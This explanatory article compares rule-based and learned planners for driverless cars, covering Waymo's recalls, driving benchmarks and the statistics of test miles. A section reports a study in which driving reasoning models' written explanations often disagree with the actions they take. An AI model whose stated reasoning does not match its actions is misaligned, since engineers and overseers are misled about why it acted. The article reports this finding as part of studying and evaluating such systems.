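The learned planner's lead over PDM-Closed in hard scenes with replayed traffic is less impressive than it looks, because researchers built the hard set from the scenes where PDM-Closed had done worst. Even so, PDM-Closed beat the learned planner in the same scenes when the other traffic reacted. A combination of the learned planner and rules scored highest every time. *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) reports that its learned planner scored about nine points higher than Diffusion Planner on interPlan, though still well below the maximum score.

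The 2023 result therefore no longer shows that rule-based planners drive better. It still shows that a planner can imitate people closely and drive badly, and that a planner with a few general rules can drive fairly well when perception is perfect.

### When two duties conflict

Suppose engineers let PDM-Closed leave its lane, and a parked lorry blocks the road beside a solid centre line. The car can't obey both the rule against crossing the line and the rule against blocking the street.

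Engineers can settle the conflict by adding up penalties. If each second of waiting adds one point and a risky overtake adds 100, the car waits for 100 seconds and then overtakes. A long wait shouldn't make a car more likely to risk hitting an oncoming cyclist. Engineers can raise the penalty for the risky overtake, but a long enough wait will outweigh any fixed penalty.

Ranked rules avoid that trade. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues set out one version in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule measures how badly a possible path would violate it, and engineers rank the rules by priority. The planner first compares paths by the highest-ranked rule and uses a lower one only to separate paths that tie. The car can then cross a solid line to get round the lorry, but the planner won't choose a collision to avoid a wait, however long. Engineers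 can also leave some rules unranked relative to each other.

The rules have to be ranked in the right order. If "never cross a solid line" ranks above "keep moving", the car will wait behind the lorry until it moves. A strict ranking also gives tiny differences too much weight, because the car would choose a path with a one-in-a-billion lower chance of collision over one that saves an hour. Engineers therefore need a threshold below which two paths count as equally safe. A ranking doesn't guarantee that such choices are correct, but it makes them visible and easy to review, and it saves writing a separate exception for each pair of rules.

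Waymo's recalls show what happens when a mature system gets a priority wrong. They are also a test of patching, the way companies handle much of the long tail in practice. After something goes wrong on the road, engineers change the software or the operating limits, and the fleet keeps driving.

### The school bus that wanted to leave

If hand-written rules work anywhere, they should work for school bus stops. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, and few driving rules are easier to write down. The situation is also not an edge case for Waymo. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, described "thousands of school bus encounters weekly".

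Waymo's cars usually stopped for school buses, but some set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's system has features that keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

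The features had been in the system for some time without causing this fault. It began with a software release on 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the system sometimes wrongly classified itself as blocking a vehicle. Both duties were sensible, and the fault appeared only when the new prediction method brought them into conflict. A team that checked its rules one at a time, or tested the new predictor only for accuracy, could easily have missed it.

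Waymo doesn't say in the filing whether the faulty part was coded or learned, and it left the cause field blank. A learned component normally handles prediction at Waymo, so the change was probably to a neural network. The features for priority vehicles could be coded rules, learned behaviour or a mixture. Without knowing which, people can't fairly cite this recall as a failure of rules or of learning.

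Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events, which implies that cars had sometimes passed school buses before the August release too. Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

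NHTSA didn't learn of a planned recall until after the fix. On 24 November, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on the agency's behalf about 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district in Texas, and whether the company had a fix and planned a recall. Eight days later, Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall. The remedy stops the system from putting "do not impede" ahead of staying stopped for a school bus.

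### What happened after the fix

The Austin school district's early complaints are limited evidence against Waymo's software fix, because some or all of the incidents may have involved cars that didn't have it yet. The district told NHTSA about five incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But the update didn't reach every car until 17 November, and the district's letter was dated 20 November.

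A later incident is harder to excuse. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus in Austin while students were boarding. The school district's police chief said the red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. Blad reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

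The best-documented case happened on 12 January 2026, and a person made the decisive mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus stopped on a four-lane road in Austin in clear daylight, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance, whose staff advise the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A sixth vehicle then passed the bus too.

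The software behaved correctly, stopping the car, until it asked for help. Five human drivers also broke the law at that bus, so the agent's error was not unusual, but the system let the car drive on after one wrong answer. Waymo could require the car to stay stopped until it detects that the bus's arms have folded, whatever the agent says. That rule would have prevented this violation, but a car that mistook a parked bus for an active one might stay stopped until someone came to move it.

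On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the 2025 fix was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it counted happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, and it wants to find out what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March, The Straits Times reported. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post whose writer read the filing.

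Although most of the incidents came after the fix, they may have become less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished the fix, and the period afterwards could be several times longer. If there were ten incidents in those two months and 15 in the next six months of school, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate had halved. NHTSA's statement shows that cars kept passing school buses, but to tell whether they did so more or less often, an outsider would need the dates of the incidents and the number of school buses the cars met.

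Waymo's defence has a similar gap, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and the police to act on it. The first event in Waymo's recall report led to no citation. Schools are also closed for much of the summer. Eight months without a citation probably means that something improved after the winter, but it doesn't show how many buses the cars passed.

The later incidents could have happened because the fix failed, remote agents gave wrong answers, or the cars misread the bus's signals. Only the first would mean that Waymo had failed to repair the conflict between its two duties. Each of these causes could make a car pass a school bus, and a patch for one would not fix the others.

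### Floodwater at 40 mph

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Like the car in the previous case, it recognised the hazard. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on faster roads, they could slow down for a potentially impassable flooded lane without stopping. Waymo describes this defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), but again gives no cause and doesn't say whether the decision not to stop came from a coded rule or a neural network.

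"Do not drive into deep water" is a good general rule, but the car has to estimate the depth. Its sensors mostly detect the surface, and a shallow puddle can look much like a metre of water over a dip in the road. A car that stopped for every puddle on a 40 mph road would risk being hit from behind. Slowing down may have been a compromise between those dangers. That is reasonable for a puddle but dangerous in a flood, because the car still enters the deep water.

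On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This kind of monitor has to predict where the water will be, though it doesn't have to measure it. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A restriction aimed at faster roads leaves slower ones open, and a storm can flood a street that nobody has marked as risky.

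When Waymo filed the recall, it was still developing a permanent fix. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgment that the company had not yet supplied one.

### Three attempts at freeway roadworks

Waymo has had more trouble with closed freeway lanes than with floods. The first incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) happened in Phoenix in April 2026, when six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

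On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction, this time by driving between the cones that marked the lane next to them as closed. Waymo says the system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception failure, and the second is a ranking error much like the one with the school bus. Waymo doesn't say how many cars made each error, or whether the parts responsible were coded or learned.

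Elliot Slade told CBS News that in May, the car he was riding in passed construction signs and flashing lights and then sped up. Better detection might have slowed the car if it hadn't recognised the construction zone, but better detection alone wouldn't have helped if the car had recognised the zone and was accelerating away from something else.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better and prioritises them more appropriately. It also slows the car when it may be in one, a sensible general precaution because the software doesn't have to be certain. Waymo added information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless vehicle had the update.

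The third failure came on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said the construction-zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

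The patrol incident may show how narrow a patch can be. Waymo's June update included a better response to emergency vehicles, but the company described that improvement as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. If the officers were slowing traffic somewhere else, the improvement might not have applied. Police can slow traffic anywhere, and drivers can stay behind them without knowing why.

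We can't tell from these incidents how many work zones the cars handled correctly, and Waymo may well have reduced the failure rate with each update. But a closed lane full of workers is dangerous enough that the regulator would not accept occasional failures. Twice, Waymo's cars returned to freeways with a fix and then drove into another closure. Roadworks differ in their signs, cones, vehicles and layout, so covering them takes more and more situation rules. Retraining a detector on the latest layouts has the same weakness.

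### When stopping is the problem

Monitors need a safe fallback, which for a driverless car is usually stopping or asking for help. Either is reasonable when a single car can't handle a situation, but on 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put many cars in that position at once.

A substation fire knocked out traffic signals across the city. Drivers should treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo said its cars were designed to do so. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car asked remote staff to confirm what it was seeing. The outage caused a surge of these requests, and cars waiting at junctions for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service.

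Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that an emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. These figures may be unreliable because the article is a news summary that gets details of another Waymo incident wrong.

The rule for dark signals seems to have been adequate. The weak point was the confirmation step, which Waymo said it had introduced as a precaution in its early days and would now adapt to a larger fleet. If remote staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 arrive, the queue grows by two every minute and reaches 120 cars after an hour. If only nine arrive each minute, there might be almost no queue. Tests with one car, or even a hundred cars on an ordinary day, would not reveal this problem.

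There is no public recall report for the outage, and outsiders can't tell from the company's description whether a coded threshold or a learned estimate of uncertainty triggered the requests. Either could have caused the jam. A monitor that looks safe in one car can block traffic across a city when the same fault affects the whole fleet. The remedy is a fallback that works when a request goes unanswered, such as treating the junction as a four-way stop and crossing slowly, or pulling over clear of it.

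## What learned driving adds and where it fails

PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from the nuPlan tests, stopped behind anything that filled its lane because its designers had given it no way to steer round obstacles. A learned planner can steer round an obstacle that nobody wrote a rule for if its training covered something similar enough, and the debate over learned driving is largely about how similar the training examples have to be.

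### Copying drivers, then practising

In imitation learning, developers train a neural network on recordings of human driving. Each training example pairs the camera images from one moment with the path the driver took over the next few seconds. The network produces its own path from the images, and the training software measures the error, for instance as the average squared distance between the two paths. The software then adjusts the network's many millions of weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network drives much like the people in the recordings.

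A planner trained to minimise its average squared error against human drivers' paths can fail when more than one path is right. Suppose a sofa lies in the road, and half the drivers pass two metres to its left and half two metres to its right. The path with the lowest average squared error runs straight into the sofa. Newer planners therefore tend to produce several candidate paths. Many use a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a plausible path, so it can pass on the left or the right without averaging the two.

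Imitation also treats all errors of the same size alike. A path 40 centimetres too far to the right adds the same amount to the error on an empty road, where it is harmless, as on a busy one, where it may kill a cyclist. Reinforcement learning addresses this by scoring outcomes. The network drives in a simulator, and a program gives it, say, one point for every 10 metres of progress and takes away 100 points for a collision. In one common method, the network generates a group of plans for the same scene, and training makes the plans that score above the group's average more likely. This works without demonstrations of the right manoeuvre, but people have to write the scoring program, so hand-written judgement enters the learned system through its rewards.

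*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) recommends imitation learning to get a competent driver quickly and reinforcement learning to refine it. Learning purely by trial and error can take millions of interactions, and a car can't make its early mistakes on a public road. A simulator avoids that danger, but the network also learns from the simulator's flaws. If the simulated drivers always brake for a car that cuts in, the network will learn to cut in.

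### How a network can handle a scene nobody coded

The network turns each scene into a long list of numbers, often called features. Training tends to give similar features to scenes that call for similar driving, because the later layers can then treat them alike. If drivers in the recordings slowed and steered round mattresses and fallen branches, a scene with a sofa will probably get similar features, since a sofa is also bulky, still and in the way. The network can then produce a sensible path without a class called "sofa".

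Pretraining lets a network learn from more than driving data. Developers first train it on a large collection of general images, video or text, then train it further on driving. A vision-language-action model, for instance, starts as a vision-language model and then learns to output driving paths. Its driving data may not include a loose horse on a road, but its pretraining data probably includes pictures and descriptions of horses bolting.

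A network can still respond wrongly, because the features that make two scenes look alike to it may not be the ones that matter for safety. Nobody can tell in advance which scenes it will confuse. PDM-Closed's weakness was visible in its design, but engineers usually have to test a network to find its weaknesses.

### Why good copying can still produce bad driving

Rare situations have little influence on training. Suppose one example in a million shows a loose horse, and the network's path in that example is wrong by 10 metres. This adds a hundred-thousandth of a metre to the average error. Improving ordinary lane-keeping by one centimetre reduces the average a thousand times as much as correcting the horse error would, so training will favour lane-keeping unless developers give the horse example extra weight.

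A planner that copies people can also drift off course because small errors compound. A car travelling at 20 metres a second with its heading one degree off drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second. After three seconds it is about a metre to the side, where the view differs from anything in recordings of people driving in the middle of their lane.

One error can lead to others, so the number of bad decisions can grow faster than the length of the trip. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second for a minute, or 600 decisions, and has a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong at each. It averages 0.06 bad decisions per trip if it always recovers at once, but about 0.0001 × 600²/2, or 18, if it never recovers, because every decision after the first error is also bad. Real cars fall in between. One remedy is to let the network drive, record the unusual positions it gets into, and have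 an expert supply the right action for each. Reinforcement learning also helps, because the network has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

A network can also rely on the wrong cue. A car moving straight ahead at a steady speed usually continues to do so, and a network can score well by extending the car's recent motion. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, cite earlier studies of nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, in which this method gave strong results without any camera images. It fails when something new appears ahead, which is when the cameras matter most.

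### Waymo's test of unusual scenes

Xu, Lin and others at Waymo built WOD-E2E, a public benchmark that tests learned planners on unusual scenes. It has 4,021 segments of driving in 11 categories, including roadworks, cyclists losing control, and animals or furniture on the road. Waymo says these situations occur in less than 0.03% of driving, a figure that comes from a search of 6.39 million miles of recordings. Automatic filters reduced the recordings to 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those.

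The result is roughly one mile in 3,100. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles, so the benchmark tests unusual driving more than once-in-a-lifetime events. Individual situations in it can be much rarer, since the 0.03% covers all the categories together.

To score a planner, Waymo's raters first chose three possible five-second paths for each scene and rated them from 0 to 10. They deducted two points for each fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or poor progress. The rater feedback score then measures how close the planner's path comes to a well-rated one after three seconds and after five. For a rated path with score s, the planner earns:

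s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here m is the distance between the two paths divided by the distance allowed, using the larger of the sideways and lengthways results. At speeds above about 25 mph, the sideways allowance is 1 metre after three seconds and 1.8 metres after five. Suppose a planner's path is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10 at both times, and no other rated path is closer. It earns 3.2 points at three seconds, because m is 1.5, and the full 10 at five seconds, for an average of 6.6. *GGDriver* (2026) notes that any average below 4 counts as 4, so scores run from 4 to 10.

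Waymo keeps the ratings for the test scenes hidden but has published those for a separate validation set. The table combines results from both. They come from Xu, Lin and colleagues, from Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NativeDrive*, from *DriveMA* (2026) and from Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*

| Planner | Validation score | Hidden test score |
|---|---|---|
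| VAD (2023) | 4.45 | – |
| UniAD (2023) | 5.78 | – |
| NaiveEMMA, Waymo's baseline (2025) | – | 7.53 |
| Poutine (2025) | – | 7.99 |
| NativeDrive-C (2026) | 7.95 | 7.86 |
| DriveMA-4B (2026) | – | 8.08 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adaptive guidance (2026) | – | 8.14 |
| Recorded human driving | 8.13 | – |

NaiveEMMA is good evidence that pretraining helps. Waymo built it by further training Gemini Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, on only the 2,037 training segments. NaiveEMMA scored about the same as Swin-Trajectory, a planner built for the challenge, which reached 7.54. The low scores of VAD and UniAD are harder to interpret. UniAD's paths were off by nearly 11 metres on average over five seconds, which may reflect unfamiliar cameras as much as unusual situations.

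The best test score now matches the score for human driving, but this doesn't show that the best planner handles rare situations as well as a person. The two scores come from different scenes, and the "human" label may be imprecise because Waymo collected its segments from both manual and autonomous driving. An average can also hide serious failures. A planner that scored the minimum of 4 in one scene out of ten and 8.6 in the rest would still average 8.14. In one example from Waymo's researchers, a plan that turned right when every rated path turned left received the minimum score.

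Some of the improvement probably comes from learning what the raters like. Poutine used the rater feedback score as the reward in reinforcement learning, while AutoVLA rewarded closeness to the recorded path and scored 7.56. Xu, Lin and colleagues consider this difference in reward the main reason Poutine gained more from reinforcement. It shows that the choice of reward matters, but also that developers can train a model on the same measure used to score it. The smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.06 overall but only 7.25 on scenes that Waymo had picked out as particularly challenging.

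The benchmark is also a weak test of anticipation. Raters picked a moment when the hazard was visible and the recorded car had already begun to respond. The planner receives the car's recent motion as an input, so braking that has already started may reveal part of the correct response. A planner could score well and still approach a school too fast. Because the test is open-loop, the planner's errors don't affect what it faces next.

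### Models that don't follow their own reasoning

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path, for instance "the right side of my lane is closed, so I will slow down and steer left". Developers hope this will help in unfamiliar situations. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenarios they recorded over two years. It includes accidents, road closures, night driving, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

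A planned path's score depends on how it compares with several reference paths. A path close to the expert's earns 10 points, the right path at the wrong speed earns 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction earns 4. Leaving the road without crashing earns 1, and crashing earns 0. Jerky or wandering paths lose up to two points in the top three categories. None of the models had trained on this dataset.

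The table gives each model's average score in normal use. For the reasoning models, it also gives scores from two other tests. In one, the researchers removed the reasoning. In the other, they ignored the driving model's path and used a simple coded model of the car's motion to carry out the actions in the written reasoning.

| Model | Normal use | Reasoning removed | Stated actions carried out |
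|---|---|---|---|
| Epona | 2.74 | – | – |
| UniAD | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to unusual scenes. That holds for OneVL and for Nvidia's two Alpamayo models, but AutoVLA scored below both UniAD and DMAD, which don't reason in words. The written reasoning doesn't seem to explain the advantage, since Alpamayo 1.5 did slightly better without it, comfortably beating the older models. Its training data and pretraining are more likely explanations, though the study didn't separate their effects.

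The models' planned actions often differed from the actions stated in their written explanations. Across ten models, including general-purpose ones, the two disagreed at least partly in 50% to 97% of scenarios. Alpamayo 2, the best planner of the ten, fully matched its stated actions in only 14%. The measure is strict, because a single mismatch in steering or acceleration fails a scenario. Still, these explanations could easily mislead an engineer trying to find out why a car did something.

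Carrying out the stated actions improved the score for eight of the ten models, all except the two Alpamayo models, so the reasoning was often better than the driving. The conversion is crude and may lower the scores of models that already plan well. Even the expert's own actions scored only 5.93 after conversion, which also makes Alpamayo 2's 5.06 look better. But the typical plan from most of these models was still closest to a reasonable path that ignored the instruction.

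Reasoning did help a little in a closed-loop test by Seo and Joa. They ran Alpamayo 1.5 in 300 simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. The model completed 243 scenes without causing a collision or leaving the road when they removed its reasoning, and 252 when they kept it. They then added a small learned controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the path at each step of refining it. With the controller, the model completed 262 scenes, and the collisions it caused fell from 13 to seven. Each scene ran only once per setting, so the gain could be partly luck, but it fits the evidence that these models do better when they follow their reasoning selectively.

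### What more data buys

Developers of learned systems often answer criticism of rare failures by pointing to their growing fleets, so it matters how quickly driving improves with data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports training a network by imitation on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving data, or nine doublings. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes the result as roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data yields a similar gain, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

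Other driving studies found a power law, in which each doubling of the data cuts the error by a fixed percentage. Progress is steady but requires a lot of data. If each doubling cuts the error by 10%, halving it takes between six and seven doublings, or about 96 times as much data.

These curves describe average performance, mostly in ordinary driving. At 30 mph, 8,192 hours is about 246,000 miles. A situation that occurs once every 10 million miles would have about a one-in-40 chance of appearing in that data. The curve could therefore look excellent even if the system failed in that situation.

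Choosing training data carefully works better than collecting more at random. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a large scaling study, ONE-Drive, in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. Xu, Cui and colleagues propose ranking scenes by a weighted sum of their danger, the network's uncertainty about them, and their distance from the existing training data. The ranking has to change as the network improves, because more training on a scene it already handles well improves it little. This method still requires the fleet to encounter the situation at least once, or a simulator that can generate it.

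Sceptics argue that there are too many kinds of rare situation for learning from fleet data to cover them all. If there were a million kinds, each occurring once every 10 billion miles, a car would meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet that had recorded a billion miles would have met about 10% of the kinds, and its cars would still meet an unfamiliar one about every 11,000 miles. With ten times as much data, the fleet would have met 63% of them, but its cars would still meet an unfamiliar one about every 27,000 miles.

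The reply is that a network doesn't need to have been trained on every kind of edge case. If it handles 99% of unfamiliar kinds correctly because they resemble something it was trained on, the fleet with a billion miles of data goes about 1.1 million miles between failures. Raising that 99% to 99.9% would make the interval ten times longer, a much larger gain than collecting ten times as much data would bring in this example. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how well networks generalise. WOD-E2E and KITScenes LongTail suggest that they have improved a lot, but neither test can establish a figure like 99%.

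Developers can also look for failures instead of waiting for them. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) describes ADV-0, a training method that pits the driving network against simulated traffic that tries to make it fail. The simulator chooses a dangerous action more often than real traffic would, according to:

chance in training ∝ chance in real traffic × exp(−J/τ)

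J is the driving network's score if the other car takes that action, and τ controls how strongly training favours actions that lower that score. Suppose another car stays in its lane 98% of the time (J = 10), merges gently 1.9% of the time (J = 5) and cuts in sharply 0.1% of the time (J = −10). With τ at 4, the sharp cut-in appears in about 12% of training runs instead of 0.1%. ADV-0 also retrains the adversary as the driving network improves, because the network's remaining failures occur in increasingly rare situations.

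That last point partly supports the sceptics, since training against a fixed set of hard cases doesn't uncover the next set. ADV-0's adversary also controls only the movements of other road users, so it can generate a car cutting in but not a sofa in the road or blinding sunlight.

### What the developers argue

Tesla has gone furthest in public towards a single network, and replaced most of its hand-written driving code in version 12. On 21 November 2026, it began sending version 15 to early-access customers and claimed "25x better handling of safety critical cases". Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the announcement and the release notes. In the notes, Tesla credits a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, which it trained on millions of internet videos. Such pretraining plausibly helps.

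The figure is unverified. The notes describe it as a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate", which isn't necessarily the same as handling critical cases 25 times better. Neither text gives the earlier rate, a definition of "critical", the number of miles or the kind of test. The same update makes driver monitoring less strict in Tesla's faster driving modes. If Tesla later reports how often customers intervene, the system could look better than it is because less attentive customers intervened less often.

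Waymo also prefers learning to hand-coding. It says the specialised modules the industry relied on early on, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for tracking cars, become impossible to maintain at scale, and that a few large models make better use of data. It trains large "teacher" models and uses them to train smaller ones that run in the car. It also uses a vision-language model for hints in scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but that model is too slow and judges space too poorly to control the car.

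Waymo rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering commands, because nobody can easily see how it reaches a decision. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues that even the largest AI models still hallucinate, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial reason to make this argument, since its rivals hope that better models will let them catch up cheaply. The KITScenes results give the argument some independent support.

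Mobileye puts the most emphasis on separate parts and redundancy. It favours two perception systems, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar, each able to support driving without the other. If each system misses a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million. But if 1% of one system's misses have a cause that also makes the other fail, such as an unusual shape that both learned to ignore, the joint rate rises to about one in a million. Redundancy is still well worth having at that rate, but multiplying the two error rates would understate the joint rate by a factor of about 100.

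Wayve and Nvidia emphasise generalisation. Wayve wants one network to drive in new cities and different car models without a detailed map of each place. Nvidia presents Alpamayo's reasoning as a way to handle rare situations. Alpamayo generalised best among the driving models in KITScenes, though apparently not because of the reasoning it wrote down. Both companies also pair the learned driver with a separate safety component, so in practice their systems are closer to Waymo's than the talk of a single network suggests.

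### A learned planner with a coded check

In the simplest combined design, a learned planner proposes several paths and hand-written code rejects any that break a fixed limit, such as a minimum distance or a maximum braking rate. The car takes the best remaining path. If none remains, it falls back on a simple action such as braking in its lane. The planner can handle situations nobody listed, and the code only has to detect an unacceptable result. The refined version of Diffusion Planner, which led the nuPlan comparison, also combined learning with rules.

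Suppose a lorry blocks the lane on a two-way street, and the learned planner proposes to pass it at 10 metres a second, which would put the car on the wrong side of the road for four seconds. A cyclist is 50 metres away, approaching at 6 metres a second. The planner gives her too little weight because most drivers in its training data overtook when the road was clear, and because she takes up little of the image. A hand-written check calculates that the gap would close at 16 metres a second and be gone in 3.1 seconds, before the car is back in its lane, so it rejects the path and the car waits. The check uses only distances, speeds and times, so the engineer who wrote it didn't have to think of lorries or cyclists.

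Now suppose a low sun hides a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The planner and the check both use the same camera-based list of objects, which doesn't include her. The planner proposes to continue at 14 metres a second. The check finds no object near the path and approves the plan, and the car reaches her in about two seconds. The check applied a sensible limit correctly, but it had no information that the planner lacked.

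A lidar-based check could have rejected the path because something solid was in the way. Without lidar, the check could still treat the glare as unknown space instead of empty road, but only if the software notices the glare. If the camera can confirm only that the first 15 metres are clear, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed of about 27 mph with a half-second delay and hard braking, so the car would have to slow from 31 mph.

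Improving the check also has limited benefit when it uses the same list of objects as the planner. Suppose 5% of the planner's dangerous proposals come from objects missing from that list, and the check catches 99% of the others. It then misses about 6% of all dangerous proposals, which makes the car about 17 times safer than the planner alone. A perfect check using the same list would make it only 20 times safer.

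A check can also reject safe plans, causing needless braking as a detector's false alarms do. Engineers can loosen the limits or use a learned check that judges context better. Waymo's AI-based validation layer, for example, draws partly on reinforcement learning. A learned check may cause less needless braking, but it can have gaps in its own training. If Waymo trained it on much the same recordings as the planner, the two could share some of those gaps.

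## Testing for situations that almost never occur

Whatever mix of rules and learning a car uses, someone has to measure how often it fails. Doing this by driving the car until it fails takes an enormous number of miles for the worst failures.

### The arithmetic of test miles

Suppose deaths caused by a car occur independently, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles with no deaths, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

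In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them. Using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they divided 3 by 0.0000000109 to get 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet has since driven more than 200 million miles, so the distance is no longer out of reach, but Waymo needed a large commercial fleet to drive that far.

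Each death during a test raises the number of miles needed to show that the death rate is below a limit. For a limit of one death per 85 million miles, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, give 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one and 535 million with two. Measuring the death rate takes far more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

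Test mileage is more useful for measuring common harms. Human drivers average 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a driverless car's injury rate is no higher. But a low injury rate doesn't prove a low death rate, because driverless cars may have a different mix of minor and severe crashes than human drivers do.

Cars can also have a good overall record and still be dangerous in a particular condition. Suppose the sun was low and ahead in 1% of the 275 million miles. With no deaths in those 2.75 million miles, the upper bound for low sun is 109 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the human average. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which isn't true of cars running the same software. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of a blizzard, which affects every car in a city, and Halloween,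 when unfamiliar-looking pedestrians all appear on one evening.

They also argue that developers generally shouldn't count miles driven before the last change that could affect safety, since a repair can introduce a new fault. Waymo's August 2025 release, after which some cars drove past school buses, supports their argument. Applied strictly, the rule would restart the count at almost every update. The three authors accept that rigorous engineering analysis could justify keeping some credit for earlier miles, but showing that a change is harmless is harder when developers retrain a network than when they edit one line of code.

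### Estimating what the fleet hasn't met

An assessor also needs to know how much of the long tail a fleet has yet to encounter. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, answers this from the fleet's own records:

chance that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all cases seen

This works because a record that is the only one of its kind in the log would have been new to a fleet that had encountered all the others. The share of such records is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the next case will be of a new kind.

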